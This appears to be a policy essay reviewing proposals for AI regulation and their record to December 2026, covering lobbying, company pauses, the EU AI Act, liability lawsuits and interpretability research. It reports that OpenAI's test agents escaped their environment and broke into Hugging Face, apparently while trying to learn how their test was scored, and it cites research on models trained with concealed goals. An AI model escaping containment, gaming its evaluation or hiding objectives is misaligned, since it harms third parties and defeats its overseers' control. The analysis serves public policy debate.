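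In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says but argues that his commercial ambitions come first. Anthropic was ahead in the race and had not delayed its plan to sell shares. Karpf thinks that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its rivals to adopt testing that it already does. He also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent, because Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and evaluators working alongside its staff for a fifth as much would eventually apply to join. Banks have supervisors on site too, but the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

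Even if Karpf is right about who benefits, he may be wrong that the proposals are bad. If Anthropic already runs a useful test, a law that makes its competitors run it could help both Anthropic and the public. The company would show its sincerity more clearly by supporting a rule that imposes a burden its rivals don't share, or that requires it to do much more than it already does.

### Lobbying, promises and pauses

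Companies have often welcomed regulation in principle while resisting specific rules. Wei and colleagues describe how industry fought the EU's plans to regulate general-purpose models. Companies sought a broad exemption for open-source models, which others can download and modify. They also tried to raise the computing power threshold for counting a model as advanced, so the strictest rules would cover fewer models. In the United States, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them.

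The three groups split unusually clearly over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic dangers and follow written safety plans. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, Scott Wiener, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, urged Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter to sign the bill, but he vetoed it.

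The employees' letter supports Klein's claim about engineers, because its signers backed a specific bill that would have bound their own companies. OpenAI's opposition to the bill counts against extending the claim to companies. OpenAI may still have wanted regulation, since a company can sincerely prefer one national law to a different law in each state. But its opposition to the state bill had an immediate effect, and a federal law might never pass.

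Anthropic's record on pausing is also mixed. In September 2023, five months after Klein's column, it published a policy under which it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whether or not its rivals stopped too. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. People who think the company is sincere can say that competition made the promise too hard to keep, while those who think it is cynical can say that it gave up the promise when it might have had to act on it. Either way, outsiders could not rely on a commitment that the company was free to withdraw, which is a good argument for the laws Klein wanted.

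Twice in 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work without needing a law or an agreement with its rivals. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at a task. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

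These pauses weaken the claim that no company can risk stopping alone, and support Barrett's view that companies can do more without waiting for government. But the second pause lasted only 11 days, and a six-month delay would give competitors much more time to catch up. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, since a model that escapes its controls can damage the company that built it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back without government intervention when the risk to their own profits is high enough.

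## Objections to the five proposals and their record since 2023

In April 2023, some critics said rules like Klein's would do more harm than good, while others said they were far too weak for the worst danger. The first objection came in a reply to twelve ideas for American AI policy published by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Muehlhauser wanted security rules, required testing, money for interpretability research and clearer liability, which overlapped with four of Klein's five priorities. He also suggested licences for developing the most advanced models and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly, though he thought the United States usually had too much regulation.

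### Premature or harmful

The economist Tyler Cowen replied that he could accept some of the ideas if regulators applied them liberally. He pointed out that new iPhones already need a regulator's consent, which has hardly hindered them. But he read a proposal for security features on advanced chips as a plan for a surveillance society, and complained that the fears behind the list had "never even been modeled". He also asked why Muehlhauser had not targeted government subsidies for AI. That was a fair question, since a government that wants to slow AI progress could start by not subsidizing it. Economists have since built some of the models Cowen wanted, including Fudenberg and Koh's, but theirs assumes a risk of disaster instead of estimating it.

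Cowen also opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for what people do with it. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find it puzzling that a technology's other uses should excuse the harmful ones, and identify six factors that determine when this defence is persuasive. Klein's version of liability avoids much of the problem because it covers only harm that a developer could reasonably have foreseen.

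Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made a fuller case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and they distrust rules that restrict it before anyone has shown harm. They argue that insurers can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so estimates of the risk are personal judgments that vary enormously. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

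Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting how many organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on releasing models for anyone to download. They think such limits would fail, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think the limits could be dangerous, because if most products relied on a few companies' models, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm wherever it comes from. Their examples in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools and hospitals find weaknesses in their software.

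This argument is strongest against licences and the strictest version of Klein's explanation standard. It is weak against audits, which Narayanan and Kapoor say both camps support, although they had seen no concrete federal action by May 2026. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. It may therefore not apply to Klein's proposal on manipulative chatbots either.

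One part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case looks weaker after the summer of 2026. They had argued that a badly behaved system would fail in unimportant settings long before anyone trusted it with important ones. In July, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's systems, so the harm came before any customer could decide whether to trust the agents. They could reply that this was the sort of early failure that leads to a redesign, and OpenAI did change its procedures afterwards, but that reply depends on early failures being small.

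### Too weak for a catastrophe

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, thought liability was sensible for ordinary harms but useless for preventing the end of humanity. Some people had suggested making AI companies buy liability insurance, so that they would face the cost of an accident before it happened. Mowshowitz replied that neither an insurer nor the US government could cover the end of humanity. Companies would therefore have no financial reason to prevent it, though they would have good reason to prevent smaller harms.

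Liability gives a company much less incentive to prevent a disaster if the damage would far exceed what the company is worth, even if people survive. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million, or half a per cent of that. If the disaster killed everyone, no court would be left to make the company pay. The executives would still have a reason to prevent it, because they would die too, but they already had that reason before the law.

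The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when a company causes a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that the company pays for the risk it took while it can still afford to. This works only if smaller accidents come first and a judge can tell how much worse they might have been.

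Mowshowitz still supported regulation and thought all twelve of Muehlhauser's ideas would help. He agreed with the common objection that regulation slows progress and protects established companies, but he expected unrestrained progress in AI to kill everyone, so he thought slowing it could be a benefit. He and Cowen could therefore agree about what a rule would do and still disagree about whether to adopt it. They disagree mostly about how likely a catastrophe is, which the design of an audit can't settle.

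### The EU's AI Act since 2023

Mowshowitz also mocked the EU's draft AI Act for its loophole covering general-purpose models. The final Act largely closed that loophole. It came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

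These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to fix problems (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is larger, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. If the company thought it had a one-in-three chance of being caught, its expected fine would be €200 million, which would deter it from rushing only if it stood to gain less than that. Losing the European market could cost it much more. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

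A July 2026 amendment to the Act, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for many high-risk uses until December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. It also banned apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. The rules for general-purpose models are now in force before those for hiring and credit scoring, which reverses the Act's priorities at the time of Klein's column.

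Klein's engineers worried most about what happens inside the companies, and the Act still has a gap there. It excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary, points out that the OpenAI agents involved in the July break-in were in internal testing, so it is unclear whether the duties applied to them.

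The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received them. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about recent incidents insufficient. The office has few people for the amount it has to check. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

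### The five proposals in December 2026

Interpretability research has progressed, but legal requirements for it have hardly advanced. The AI Act requires developers to document their models but not to explain what happens inside them, and Congress has not passed the explanation requirement that Schumer wanted. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an experiment in which four teams tried to find the concealed goal a model had been trained to pursue. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Because the successful teams also searched the training data, interpretability alone may not have been enough. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted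 its focus from fully understanding models to safety work that could help within about 18 months. The team wants to catch bad behaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal, and to trace the causes of incidents. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Meeting Klein's standard would require the full understanding that both teams no longer treat as their main aim.

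On security, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect the models and the computers that hold them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for protecting unreleased models from theft. Neither law specifies how strong the protection must be. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks companies to plan for insiders and for attackers outside government, and leaves other threats largely to their judgment. Klein was worried about foreign governments, which are much harder to keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of protection, of which only the highest is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Klein also did not consider that companies' own agents might get out, as happened in the incidents of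 2026.

Evaluations and audits have changed the most since Klein's column. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, and lets the AI Office run its own tests. Illinois goes further on outside checks by requiring yearly third-party audits, according to Huxiu. The Paris Call, which several governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, is voluntary. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), a phrase that leaves them room to decide when evaluation is appropriate. They also promise to have a way to shut down their models, including during training.

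The Paris Call could still make evaluations easier to compare, because its signers agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it sets no shared limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Ignoring the Paris Call might embarrass a company, whereas refusing an evaluation under the AI Act could lead to a fine. Neither the Act nor the Call resolves Klein's doubts about what passing an audit proves.

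Liability is moving faster through the courts than through legislatures. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. California sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026), which is close to the test Klein proposed.

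The suits differ in what the states must prove. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it is often uncertain whether AI caused a harm, and a person who dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot may have had many other troubles. California does not face that problem in establishing who broke into Hugging Face, so its harder task may be to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in. The October and November cases are too new to show how courts will treat either claim. Meanwhile, a European directive due to apply from 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim compensation for injuries from a defect without proving that the maker was careless.

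Some laws now address Klein's concern about humanness, though they are milder than his wish to stop companies making any money from AI manipulation. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI, and it bans some manipulative systems. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know to be children that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. These reminders wouldn't have addressed Klein's worry about Pi, because he knew it was a machine and still liked talking to it.

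Character.AI, a business built on such attachments, let users talk to invented characters and was once worth more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used it (Futurism, October 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's announcement, the sale will include users' data, except for the data of people under 18. Klein feared what a company might do with everything a companion had learned about someone, but users also have to worry about what the company's creditors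 might do with it.

### Did a visible failure lead to legislation?

Klein predicted in July 2023 that Congress would act only after something went wrong, probably something banal. The Take It Down Act of 2025, a narrow federal law, fits his prediction well. It criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, after teenage victims and their families had campaigned for the law. California's law on companion chatbots followed the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. In both cases voters could easily understand the harm and imagine it in their own families.

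The EU adopted its rules for general-purpose models in 2024, and California and New York passed their AI safety laws in 2025, all before any comparable failure. These laws don't refute Klein's prediction, which was about Congress, but they show that a legislature can act on a danger before it causes a disaster.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was the clearest test so far. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored (August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The failure was public and a leading company was responsible, but it did not directly affect many voters the way an emptied bank account or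 a power cut would have.

Most of the official response used powers governments already had. The AI Office's authority took effect within weeks of the break-in, but on a date the EU had set years earlier. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, and that he urged the office to be more active. California went to court. By early December the break-in had not led to a federal law containing Klein's proposals.

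It may still do so, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But candidates had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so any law might deal with those subjects before model security or audits. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local contests, but it found that campaign groups in favour of AI safety had done well and the industry's groups badly. It judged strong legislation much more likely than before. A bill would still need President Trump's signature.
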